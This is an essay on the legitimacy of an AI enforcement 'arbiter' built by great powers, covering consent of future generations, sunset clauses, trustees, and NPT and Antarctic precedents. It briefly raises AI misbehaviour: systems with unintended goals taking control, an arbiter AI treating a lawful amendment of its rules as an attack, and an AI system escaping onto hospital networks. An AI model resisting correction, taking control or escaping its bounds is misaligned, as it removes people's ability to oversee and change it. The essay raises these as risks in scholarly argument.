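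Finnveden and colleagues regard the parts about storage and defence as solid. They are less sure that AI systems would stay loyal, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are especially confident about a period of millions of years on Earth, since a society willing to give up growth and new technology could avoid most causes of change. Barring an encounter with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, but they consider only a probability of at least 20 percent fairly well supported. They also assume that people can solve a simplified version of the alignment problem (making AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend), which nobody has done yet. If nobody does, they expect AI systems with other goals to take control, which would be no better for the girl in C.

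They do not claim that anyone will build such an institution or that people would want to. They also think humanity might settle on similar values after long reflection, in which case it would matter less who acted first.

### The ways out that would close

All past empires fell or changed, but Finnveden and colleagues think this tells us little about an institution run by AI. Foreign armies ended some regimes, including Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which lasted twelve years, but a worldwide institution would face no foreign armies. Other regimes changed when their leaders died. The economist Bryan Caplan thought this was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, although an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would last only four years longer. AI systems need not die. New technology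 has also changed people's values, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism, but a dominant institution could survive such changes or prevent them. Coups and revolutions often need soldiers who switch sides, and AI soldiers might never do so.

Each of these causes of instability was also a way for people to escape a bad government. Germans who hated the Nazis could hope that the Allies would win, and Russians who hated Stalin could hope to outlive him. People born under an arbiter could hope for neither, so they would depend on whatever means of change its builders had left them.

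The arbiter's builders could leave people not yet born some say over its rules. Finnveden and colleagues think that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe, but that it might be good to make some things last, such as basic human rights. They suggest an institution that resists all change except through a few processes its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Nobody could overthrow it, but people could still vote to change it. The arbiter could therefore stay in power much longer than any particular set of its rules.

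The rules could become permanent without the builders ever deciding to make them so. An institution could first make itself secure for a few decades, then use those decades to become secure for centuries. By then it would already have most of the inspection and enforcement it needed, so further stability might take little extra effort. Founders who sincerely thought they were making a temporary arrangement could end up with a permanent one, and outsiders would never have had a single vote that gave them a chance to stop it.

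### Nineteen years

In a letter of 6 September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson denied that one generation may bind the next. He was then the American minister in France, where an assembly was drafting a constitution. He started from a principle he considered self-evident, that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it produces but do not own it outright. If a man could burden his land with debts that his successors had to pay, he could consume in one lifetime what several later generations would have lived on, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

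Jefferson argued that every law and constitution should expire after one generation, and that anyone who enforced it for longer was committing "an act of force, and not of right". Because generations overlap, he counted one as over when half the adults alive at the founding would be dead. By a French table of 23,994 deaths, this took 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. People live longer now, and by Statistics Times' age figures the median adult is about 43. That person can probably expect some 35 more years, so Jefferson's method would give an arbiter about 35 years.

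He also wrote that, by the law of nature, generations relate to each other as independent nations do. On that view, the girl in C is like a third state. If a treaty between two powers cannot bind C without C's agreement, a treaty that C signs in 2028 cannot bind her in 2080 without her agreement.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied the following February that the idea was a great one but did not altogether fit human affairs. He argued that a constitution that kept expiring would lose the respect that comes with age. Each expiry would encourage new factions, and if they could not agree in time, the country might have no government at all. Letting property laws expire would be worse, because everyone who stood to gain from a new division of property would fight everyone who stood to lose. Letting an arbiter between two armed rivals expire seems to be among the most dangerous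 cases, since even a short gap could start the war it was there to prevent.

Madison also rejected the principle itself. Some debts benefit people who are not yet born, such as money borrowed to repel an invasion whose effects would have lasted for generations. He thought it fair to pass on such debts as long as those who inherited them owed no more than they had received. By that standard, the girl in C could owe a good deal to an arbiter that had prevented a catastrophe, including respect for a cap she found inconvenient, but only in proportion to how much she had benefited.

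For everything else, Madison relied on tacit assent, which he inferred when people did not object. Jefferson's own scheme needs something like it, because a person who turns 21 a year after a constitution takes effect must live under it for 18 years without having voted on it. But tacit assent is harder to infer from someone born under an unchangeable arbiter. She is like Hume's passenger, who was carried aboard a ship asleep and would drown if he left, because she did not choose the arbiter's authority and cannot escape it.

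Madison seems right that a fixed expiry date for everything would be reckless. But Jefferson had a good answer to the suggestion that future people need no expiry date because they can repeal what they dislike. He pointed out that the people cannot easily assemble, that factions and bribery corrupt their representatives, and that every proposal faces obstacles. A law that lapses by itself is therefore easier to escape than one that somebody has to repeal. Repeal would be much harder still if it required both builders to agree, as relaxing the limits does in the MIRI draft.

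### Leaving enough and as good

Perhaps the living can make lasting rules as long as they leave their successors able to govern themselves. Thompson (2010), in *Representing future generations*, calls this democratic trusteeship. He argues that democracies favour the living because voters are impatient, politicians serve short terms and older citizens are numerous. We can't look after every interest of future citizens, since we don't know whether they will want national parks or even need renewable fuel. But they will surely need some way to decide these questions together.

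Thompson adapts John Locke's rule that a person may take land if "enough, and as good" remains for others. On his less demanding version, future citizens should have at least as much capacity to make collective decisions as present citizens have. On the more demanding version, the living should give future citizens as much control as possible without reducing their own. Under either version, the builders owe self-government to whoever is born rather than to particular people, so the non-identity problem does not arise.

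The less demanding version gives the girl very little if her starting point is C under its general. Present citizens there decide almost nothing, so the builders could leave her nothing to decide and still satisfy it. The more demanding version avoids this problem, and a broader reading of the less demanding one might too. When the general eventually falls, C's people could choose their own AI policy if no arbiter prevented it. An unchangeable cap would deny that choice to them as well as to him.

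Thompson argues that the further ahead we look, the less sense it makes to separate foreigners from future citizens, because borders change and people move. Future Americans may well descend from people who now live in C. An American voter who accepted an arbiter because her own government controlled it could not be sure that her great-great-grandchildren's government would control it too.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

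Trusteeship can also support rules that later majorities find hard to repeal, because extinction or permanent tyranny would end people's ability to govern themselves. Finnveden and colleagues note that many groups would agree to permanently rule out some disasters, because these disasters must not happen even once. They add that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later.

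Suppose later generations review a ban on the most dangerous AI every 20 years, with a 2 percent chance each time that they repeal it and destroy themselves. After 50 reviews, or a thousand years, the chance that they have done so is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A permanent ban looks wise on those figures. But if people learn more about AI and the risk halves at each review, the total stays below 4 percent however long the reviews go on. The case for permanence therefore depends heavily on whether later generations will judge these dangers better than we do. That case must also allow for the chance that the ban is a mistake, since nobody could correct a permanent one.

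West Germany's founders faced a similar choice in 1949, sixteen years after a German parliament voted to let Hitler rule without it. Article 79 of their constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic democratic principles or its protection of human dignity. Yet Article 146 allows the German people to replace the whole constitution with another they freely adopt. The founders made it very hard for one majority to take the vote away from later ones, but left later majorities free to make other changes.

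An arbiter could likewise protect some of its own rules from change and leave others open to revision. Bans on projects likely to kill everyone and on anyone seizing permanent power deserve protection because they preserve the choices of people in 2100. A cap of 10²⁴ operations does not, because it is its drafters' guess and their successors will know more. Terms that preserve the present ranking of states don't deserve it either, because they protect nobody from extinction.

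### Waiting for the expiry date

A sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it, would answer Jefferson's worry but bring back the commitment problem that the arbiter was supposed to solve. Suppose the earlier figures for the rivals A and B are yearly values. A can fight now and get 40 a year, or accept an arbiter that guarantees it 60 a year until the mandate ends, after which a stronger B will leave it with 30. If A's leaders look 60 years ahead, they fight when the mandate is 10 years, because A would average only 35 a year, and accept when it is 30 years, because A would average 45. They would be indifferent at 20 years, so Jefferson's 19 would be slightly too short.

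A sunset clause need not ruin the bargain if the date is far enough away. If a 30-year mandate started in 2028, most people alive when it ended would have been born before it began. Leaders who cared mainly about the next decade or two would accept a shorter mandate.

The date would also let a rival prepare. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships to 35,000 tons and allowed any party to end it after 1936 by giving two years' notice. Japan, which resented its smaller share of ships, gave notice in December 1934. Its navy had already begun designing battleships nearly twice as large as the treaty allowed, and it started building the first, the *Yamato*, in November 1937. Under an arbiter, B could spend the last years of the mandate training engineers and stockpiling parts without breaking any rule, then race ahead when the cap lapsed.

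Periodic renewal is safer if the parties expect to renew, and it gives weaker states some leverage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and its members then had to decide whether to continue it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Countries without nuclear weapons obtained new promises on disarmament and a stronger review process, but they gave up the next expiry date. Many have complained since that the nuclear powers did not keep those promises. The outsiders in an arbiter treaty would have reason to remember this if the builders offered them benefits in return for a permanent mandate.

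A renewal vote also needs a rule for what happens if it fails. If the arbiter would then shut down, a single large state might threaten to block renewal unless the others pay it. If the arbiter would carry on, whoever likes the present rules can block renewal to keep them. A compromise would be to let its powers lapse in stages. The arbiter might lose any authority over territory or markets at once and authority over the general cap after five years, but keep the power to enforce the ban on catastrophic projects until the parties had a replacement. This would reduce the danger of a gap in enforcement, though the power that is hardest to remove would last longest.

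Letting later majorities amend the treaty avoids an expiry date that a rival could exploit. But amending can be made so hard that the power is worthless, as Jefferson feared, or so easy that the arbiter protects nobody. Sweden's parliament amends the constitution by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. An arbiter treaty could require two worldwide votes ten years apart, with the arbiter enforcing the old rule in the meantime. B could then not escape its promises by winning over a temporary majority, and people born in 2060 would have a realistic chance to change the cap during their lives. This looks better to me than a single expiry date, provided that no builder has a permanent veto and the arbiter is designed to accept the result. Otherwise, an AI trained to guard its original values against drift might treat an amendment as an attack.

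### Speaking for the unborn

Somebody could also speak for future people while the builders are still negotiating. In *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, Tremmel (2021) argues for offices that represent the future citizens of their own state. The political theorist Kristian Skagen Ekeli has proposed reserving seats in parliament for such representatives. Each citizen would cast a second vote to choose these representatives, who could delay bills.

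Thompson objects that no number of seats would be right, since nobody knows how many future citizens there will be, and that only people alive now could elect or dismiss these members. He prefers independent trustees, modeled partly on the tribunes of ancient Rome, who protected the common people, could veto laws, and answered to no one else while in office. A modern version might be a commission of experts or an assembly of ordinary citizens. He thinks such trustees are more likely to have too little power than too much.

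Wales has perhaps the best-known working example of a public office for future generations. Under a 2015 law, Welsh public bodies must consider the long-term effects of what they do, and ministers appoint a Future Generations Commissioner for a seven-year term. The commissioner can review how a public body makes decisions and publish recommendations. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow them unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to the same goal, and it must publish its response. The commissioner cannot veto a decision or fine anyone.

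Commissioners for future generations have a modest record. The first in Wales, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway around Newport that would have cost well over £1 billion. The Welsh government cancelled the road in 2019, although a planning inspector had supported it. Ministers also worried about the cost and about damage to wetlands, so her influence is hard to judge. In the same year a High Court judge refused to let opponents of a school closure rely on the law that established her office, because the duty it created was too general. In 2001 Israel created a stronger office, whose commissioner could delay a bill while he examined it. Parliament let the post lapse when his term ended in 2006. Officials who found either office inconvenient could get rid of it, and the future people it served could not defend it.

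The UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future. Governments promised to take account of people not yet born in their decisions, and to meet in 2028 to review progress. The declaration is not legally binding. It took note of a proposal for a UN envoy for future generations, but it gave nobody the power to block or delay a decision on their behalf. C could still quote the declaration against builders who had endorsed it and then proposed a permanent cap.

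An arbiter treaty could, for example, give a trustee for people not yet born one of the digital keys needed to change the arbiter's rules. The trustee could use the key only to delay changes that later people could not reverse, such as removing the amendment procedure. The delay would give living opponents time to organise. But this power would also make the trustee worth bribing, and someone born in 2060 could not dismiss a trustee who took a bribe in 2030. The treaty would therefore need several trustees, serving on terms like those of the court's judges, and they should publish their reasons whether or not they use the key.

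## The charge of joint great-power rule

A trustee for people not yet born might delay an irreversible change, but the builders would still write the arbiter's rules and impose them on everyone else. To many outsiders, it would look as if two rivals had stopped fighting in order to rule the world together. Such joint rule by two or more powers over a territory or an order that others live in is called a condominium.

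### Two rulers on one island

From 1906 to 1980, Britain and France ran a literal condominium in the New Hebrides, a group of Pacific islands that is now Vanuatu, with two police forces and two sets of laws. Disputes that neither would leave to the other went to a Joint Court, which had a British judge, a French judge and a president chosen by the King of Spain. The islanders, who were most of the population, were citizens of neither country and needed a paper signed by both administrations to travel abroad. The court was designed to be fair between Britain and France, which did little for the islanders. An arbiter that was perfectly impartial between the United States and China could leave Country C in the same position.

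In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the international relations theorist Hedley Bull applied the idea to the whole world. Great powers can divide the world into spheres of influence, or they can promote common policies everywhere, which he called a concert or condominium. The word "concert" suggests less government than "condominium". In a concert, the powers consult one another and then act through their own officials and armies, so any of them can refuse. In 1820, for example, Austria, Prussia and Russia claimed a right to put down revolutions in other countries, and Britain would not join them. An arbiter that acts automatically would remove that chance to refuse and bring a concert much closer to a condominium.

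Single-state hegemony differs from joint rule because one power leads and the others adjust. Forethought's American-led AGI project is closer to hegemony than to joint rule. Trusteeship also puts outsiders in charge, but they must govern for the inhabitants' benefit and prepare them to govern themselves. The United Nations supervised eleven trust territories after the Second World War, and the last, Palau, became independent in 1994. The enforcer's builders would be trustees in this sense only if they planned to give up control.

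The legal scholar Gerry Simpson's *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2004) uses the term "legalised hegemony" for an order in which the law gives a few powerful states special rights and weaker states recognise their higher status. The veto in the UN Security Council is the best-known example. Weaker states have sometimes withheld that recognition. At The Hague in 1907, the great powers backed a plan for a world court of seventeen judges, with eight seats permanently reserved for themselves and the rest rotating among the other countries. Ruy Barbosa of Brazil led the opposition, the conference could not agree on how to choose the judges, and the court never opened. The great powers building an AI arbiter could avoid such a defeat by not putting their plan to a conference of other states.

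Bull thought great powers keep their position tolerable partly by leaving it vague, because spelling out all their privileges would offend other states more than the international order could bear. He also advised them to satisfy some demands for change and to bring rising states in as partners. An arbiter makes this vagueness difficult, because its design has to specify exactly who may change the cap.

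### How an arbiter might freeze the ranking of states

The charge against the builders rests on three premises:

1. The builders gain from the present distribution of power.
2. The arbiter enforces rules that the builders wrote.
3. Outsiders can no longer balance against the builders, leave the arrangement or wait for the builders to decline.

The arbiter therefore makes the present distribution of power permanent.

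A treaty that fixes shares of AI computing could prevent outsiders from overtaking the enforcer's builders. Suppose the builders have 85 units of computing and everyone else has 15. If the builders' stock grows by 10 percent a year and the outsiders' by 30 percent, the outsiders will overtake them in the eleventh year, unless a treaty first fixes the shares at 85 and 15.

The premise that the builders gain from the present distribution holds for both of them relative to C, but less clearly relative to each other. A power that expects to rise would rather wait. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, argues that China has good reasons to reject a slowdown, since its models are catching up with America's and it is adding electricity generation much faster. A ceiling now would stop China just as those advantages began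 to matter. China might still sign to avoid a war, as B did in the example of two rivals, but not because it liked the current ranking.

The builders wrote the rules, but those rules can still apply equally to everyone. If the cap on training is 10²⁴ operations for all, neither C nor the builders may train a larger model. But the builders' companies would probably keep using the larger models they trained before the cap, and C could never build models to match them. The cap would therefore preserve the builders' lead unless they retired or shared those larger models.

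Of the three premises, the one about balancing is the most doubtful as a description of the present, because outsiders can still turn to one great power when another refuses them. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam, and Egypt got the money from the Soviet Union. Small states still use this method. Dhanani (2026) finds in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that countries in the Global South have more choice of AI suppliers as China, India and the Gulf states expand what they offer. According to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026), Washington and Beijing are both courting Southeast Asia for AI partnerships even while they look for ways to manage the risks together.

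A joint arbiter would take away much of this leverage. C could still buy software from India, but it could no longer tell Washington it would turn to Beijing for protection, because both would enforce the same rules. Leaving would be no easier under the withdrawal terms in MIRI's draft. Finnveden and colleagues think an enforcer could last for millions of years, so waiting for its builders to decline might not help either.

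Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the arbiter controls whatever determines a country's power. Germany and Japan gave up nuclear weapons by treaty and still became two of the world's largest economies. An arbiter that banned a few catastrophic projects might likewise leave countries free to gain power through trade, education and ordinary technology. But AI may come to drive growth in almost every industry, so a low general cap on AI could hold back a poor country's whole economy in a way that a ban on warheads never did.

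### A treaty that sorted countries by date

The nearest precedent for two rivals writing a rule for the world is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In August 1967, during the Vietnam War, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that definition. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

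In return, the other members have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI requires all members to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. The two superpowers' drafts had no binding article on disarmament and no time limit. Non-aligned countries pressed for Article VI, and Italy and others wanted a limited term, which was set at 25 years. The UN General Assembly commended the text in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Outsiders therefore shaped the bargain, but they could not remove the division into two classes. Amendments need the agreement of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

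João Augusto de Araújo Castro, then Brazil's ambassador to the UN, argued that the treaty froze the distribution of world power. He said it institutionalized inequality between countries and assumed that strong states were mature and responsible while weak ones were not. He thought the Security Council froze power in the same way, and he warned that the freeze would extend to science and technology. His argument is very close to C's complaint, because a country could count as responsible just for having built the bomb early, and the builders would be allowed their larger models just for having trained them before the cap.

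Brazil and India both abstained from the 1968 UN vote on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Brazil stayed out for thirty years, and India has never joined. Indian diplomats objected that the treaty would stop new countries from getting the bomb but let the existing nuclear powers build as many as they liked. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and several weapons in 1998. In 2008 the countries that control nuclear exports exempted India from their main restriction, although it had not signed the treaty. India could resist because the treaty had no machine to enforce it. If one had disabled India's reactors in the early 1970s, India would have had nothing to bargain with.

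When the treaty's 25 years ran out in 1995, states without nuclear weapons outnumbered the nuclear powers by more than thirty to one, and a simple majority could decide how long to extend it. Indonesia and several others wanted a series of fixed periods, each of which would have given them another chance to demand disarmament. The United States and its allies campaigned for a permanent extension, and Canada collected more than a hundred signatures for it. Venezuela's chief delegate, who had argued for a single further period of 25 years, resigned after his government changed sides. The conference's president then declared that a majority supported permanent extension, and nobody insisted on a vote.

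American pressure explains only part of this result. Weaker states can benefit from a rule even if it favours stronger ones. Many governments worried more about a neighbour's bomb than about Washington's, and they wanted the ban to last. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today.

The record on disarmament is much worse. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000, largely because the Cold War ended and its two main rivals made deals with each other. The last of those deals, the New START treaty, has now lapsed. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026), a hostile commentary for Newsweek, points out that its expiry on 5 February 2026 left the American and Russian arsenals without limits for the first time in over half a century. China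 has meanwhile passed 600 warheads.

Outsiders have found nobody to enforce Article VI. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, filed cases against all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. In 2016 the court dismissed all three without ruling on disarmament, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands sued. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

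The NPT therefore gives some support to both sides. It shows that outsiders may accept and even prefer an unequal rule when they fear what would happen without it. It also supports Araújo Castro's suspicion that the weak would have to keep their promises while the strong put theirs off, because inspectors count the uranium in non-nuclear states but no one can compel a nuclear power to negotiate disarmament.

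An arbiter could in principle repair this fault. Suppose the NPT had required the nuclear powers to cut their stocks by 5 percent a year from 1968, when they had about 39,000 warheads between them, and an arbiter had enforced it. After 58 years, about 2,000 warheads would remain (39,000 × 0.95⁵⁸). But the nuclear powers would have had to write that obligation into the treaty, and in 1967 they offered no binding promise to disarm.

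### The club that governs Antarctica

Twelve countries with scientists in Antarctica, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. Seven of them claimed parts of the continent. The treaty put those claims on hold, banned military bases and nuclear explosions, and let members inspect one another's stations. The twelve then decided together how the continent should be run, and each could block a decision. Any UN member could join. The founders kept their votes whether or not they did research, but a newcomer could take part in decisions only while it was doing substantial research in Antarctica, such as by running a station.

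In 1982 Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, challenged the Antarctic Treaty's members at the UN General Assembly, arguing that uninhabited land belonged to the international community and that rich countries should not divide it up as they had divided the colonies. The members had just begun negotiating rules for mining, so there seemed to be a lot of mineral wealth to divide. In 1983 Malaysia, with Antigua and Barbuda, put the "Question of Antarctica" on the General Assembly's agenda. For years afterwards, Malaysia and its allies passed resolutions that asked for more information and wider sharing of any benefits, and called on the treaty's members to exclude South Africa's apartheid government. Most of the treaty's voting members refused to take part in those votes.

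The treaty's voting membership still grew, from 14 countries when Mahathir spoke to 26 by the end of 1990, including Brazil, India and China. From 1983 non-voting parties could also attend meetings. Malaysia's campaign probably helped, since the members had an obvious interest in winning over its larger allies, but countries also had their own reason to join before anyone settled the rules on mining. In 1989 Australia and France turned against the mining agreement that members had reached the year before, and in 1991 the members banned mining instead, so they could no longer keep the minerals for themselves as Malaysia had feared. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011, after its scientists had started working at other countries' bases, but it still has no vote.

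The treaty now has 29 voting members, which together have a little over half of the world's people. A founding group of twelve can evidently share power without losing it. But a country that can't afford a polar research programme has no vote. Expansion has also slowed, with only three new voting members since 1990. Each member can block an applicant, and in 2024 the members failed to agree on admitting Canada and Belarus.

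The builders of an arbiter could copy the better part of this design by giving a vote to any country that helped to test the arbiter or hosted a laboratory for checking dangerous models. They could also pay poor countries' costs of doing so, so that a vote did not depend on wealth. But it was easy to be generous over Antarctica, because nobody lives there permanently and mining was not yet profitable. Malaysia could ignore the treaty for decades without losing anything at home, whereas C would live under the arbiter from the first day.

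### Whether outsiders would be better off with the rivals apart

The builders can reply to C that the arbiter would restrain them too. C cannot now stop an American or Chinese company from training a system that endangers everyone, but an honest arbiter could. The strength of this reply depends on which acts the treaty forbids. If the arbiter only stops the builders from cheating each other, they remain as free as before to sanction or invade C. If it also stops them from disabling C's networks or training models above the cap, C gains protection that no court now provides.

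The builders can also argue that open rivalry would be worse. The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union fed wars in Korea, Vietnam and Angola that killed millions of people, few of them American or Soviet. But Egypt used the same rivalry to get a dam built. So C's view of joint rule will depend partly on whether rival great powers would be likely to court C or fight over it. A race towards dangerous AI might leave no country able to stay neutral, and in that case even a country the powers were courting should prefer a joint arbiter.

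Joint rule has an advantage over rule by one power because each ruler has a reason to expose the other's abuses. If the United States controlled the arbiter alone, C could not ask anyone to block an American order. If China shared control, C could at least complain to Beijing.

But rivals can also make deals at an outsider's expense. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria each took a piece of Poland, sizing the pieces so that none of the three gained an advantage over the others, and by 1795 they had taken the rest. An arbiter whose task was to preserve the balance between its two builders would have no reason to object if they took equal amounts from different outsiders. The treaty would have to forbid such gains even when both builders agreed to them. The night-watchman proposal's exception for an invasion of Taiwan would instead permit one.

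### Washington, Shanghai and Shenzhen

No government has proposed a joint arbiter, but in 2026 the leaders of the United States and China began talking about AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). After the Washington summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The two governments' statements match closely, except that the Americans wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and the Chinese wrote "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

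A hotline lets two governments warn each other before an accident turns into a crisis. C is safer if they do, and the hotline does not make either government a ruler. But C is not connected to it, so if an American system escaped and spread to the computers in C's hospitals, Beijing might hear about it before C did.

The leaders went little further in Shenzhen. Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on its risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) relates one substantive agreement, reported by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that AI should not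 be autonomous in major military actions and that a human should always be involved. An arbiter that could launch weapons on its own verdict would violate that agreement. One that only disabled data centres might not count as military, though C would probably disagree.

Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping on 19 November, and the three leaders issued a "peace declaration". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without setting a date, and said they would reform the UN. They also defended the immunity of state officials from international courts, which matters to Putin because the International Criminal Court has issued a warrant for his arrest. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the London analyst Jonathan Eyal sums up this pushback against courts as "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." But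 Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, which makes the meeting a loose concert of powers at most.

Other governments worried that the meeting might start a habit of settling matters without them. Croucher notes that Volodymyr Zelensky had feared a deal on Ukraine behind his back, although none emerged. European allies met in Berlin on the same day. *Yalta 2.0 at Shenzhen?* (Eyal, 2026) argues that Europe should fear the format more than the text, because three powers able to settle its security now meet without it. Governments that grow used to settling matters in groups of two or three are unlikely to include others when they design an arbiter for AI.

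Other countries also face pressure to pick a supplier, and perhaps a side. At their June summit, the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the leading American models, while China's foreign minister invited every country to join a new AI organisation (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). AsiaOne reports that in November the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. A data centre owner in Malaysia, for example, may therefore have to choose between American chips and Chinese customers.

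Twenty-nine countries founded China's organisation on 16 July by signing an agreement in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency, describes it as an independent body that will uphold the UN Charter and work by "extensive consultation". Its founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil. China also offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

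The 29 founders are 15 percent of the UN's members, a much larger group than two states. Poorer states have something to gain from a body that treats them as founders rather than latecomers. But the body is based in Shanghai, outside the UN system, and one of the two states most likely to build an arbiter created it. If C joined, it would get training and a seat among other outsiders, but no seat in the talks between Washington and Beijing.

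Some outsiders have welcomed it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said it could become a leading institution for AI worldwide. At the same event, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that AI could not be governed by a handful of countries or companies and that every nation needed a seat.

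The UN has also tried to set up such a table. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which every member state can take part. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. These bodies are open to C in a way that the summits are not, but they cannot make binding rules and cover only non-military uses of AI.

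European governments are unusual among the outsiders because they are rich and experienced at writing rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, endorsed a slower pace for frontier AI in September, and eight EU countries backed a call at the UN to control the most advanced models. García Herrero writes that neither had any effect on the summit in Washington. She expects the two great powers to manage their own incidents while the United States leads a club of allies and China leads one for the Global South. She expects Europe to regulate products it does not make. Vashistha (2026), in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, complains more broadly that most of the world has little say in how anyone builds, tests or governs the technology.

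The European governments are asking for more control of advanced AI, which matters for the charge of joint rule because the arbiter's builders may be tempted to treat every objection to it as an objection to safety. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The G20 also includes India, Indonesia and Brazil, but by July American officials had already thinned out the summit's agenda and cast the summit as a backdrop for the Trump-Xi meeting, according to sources quoted in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026).

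### Founding by democracies alone

If the trouble with an American–Chinese arbiter is that China's government answers to no voters, a group of democracies might seem a better founder. In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies to coordinate AI regulation, share advanced chips among trusted partners and keep the chips from adversaries. He did not propose an arbiter, but the same coalition could build one.

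The nine founders that Forethought suggests for its AGI project are all democracies. Together they have about 770 million people, or 9 percent of humanity, compared with 21 percent for the United States and China. But all 770 million live under governments that voters can remove, while in the US-China pair only the 350 million people in the United States do. Buchanan and Keohane would give the consent of such governments extra weight, though all nine electorates are foreign to C.

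In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that a closed group would lack the means to verify compliance and would also lack legitimacy. Inspectors need to see where the dangers are, and some of the most important data centres are in China. People are also more likely to respect rules they helped to write. Ryan adds that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although weak hospitals and poor cyber defences leave many of them especially exposed. A coalition that claims authority because it is democratic also weakens that claim by excluding most people from making its rules.

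Ryan's objection about verification is especially serious for an arbiter, which is supposed to solve a problem between rivals. A coalition that leaves out the main rival does not solve it. China would face an enforcer built by its opponents, and would have the same reason to strike early that A had when B was growing stronger. China already sees such plans this way. When Amodei later called for AI companies to slow down, he paired this with tighter export controls to preserve the democracies' lead, and a Chinese state newspaper called it a Cold War playbook, as García Herrero recounts.

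A defender of the coalition could reply that including China gives its government a veto over any protection for free speech or elections, and that a small group can start sooner. The European Union, for example, began with six members and now has 27. But those six could pool their coal and steel without claiming any right over Poland's, so the argument is stronger for an organisation that sets standards for its own members than for one that can shut down computers in other countries.

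Ryan prefers the example of the NPT and its inspectors, because their founders designed them for rivals as well as friends. He calls that system imperfect and contested, and Araújo Castro's objection shows one reason why. Almost every country eventually joined, yet the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 kept their privileges. Ryan therefore also wants the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks to help set the standards for testing AI from the start, and a body with wider membership than any coalition to have the power to restrict dangerous systems.

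## Whether later approval can repair an exclusive founding

The builders might offer Country C a different bargain. They would set up the arbiter without the outsiders, arguing that somebody has to start, and everyone could vote on it later.

The founding powers have a respectable argument for starting alone. No institution can draw its authority from procedures that it has yet to create. Before the world can vote on an arbiter, somebody must decide whether states or people vote, and how large a majority the proposal needs. A vote on those questions would need rules of its own, and so on without end. Rousseau noticed a similar circle in *The Social Contract* (1762). To found good institutions, a new people would already need the public spirit that such institutions produce. At some point somebody has to act without authorisation, so every founding is partly unauthorised.

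The founding problem excuses the builders for not holding a vote under the arbiter's rules before those rules existed. But it excuses only what no founder could avoid, and the builders could have avoided shutting C out of the talks. If it excused everything, it would also excuse the general who seized power in C, since he founded a regime too. The builders can also turn to parliaments, courts and the UN General Assembly, which Rousseau's imaginary people did not have.

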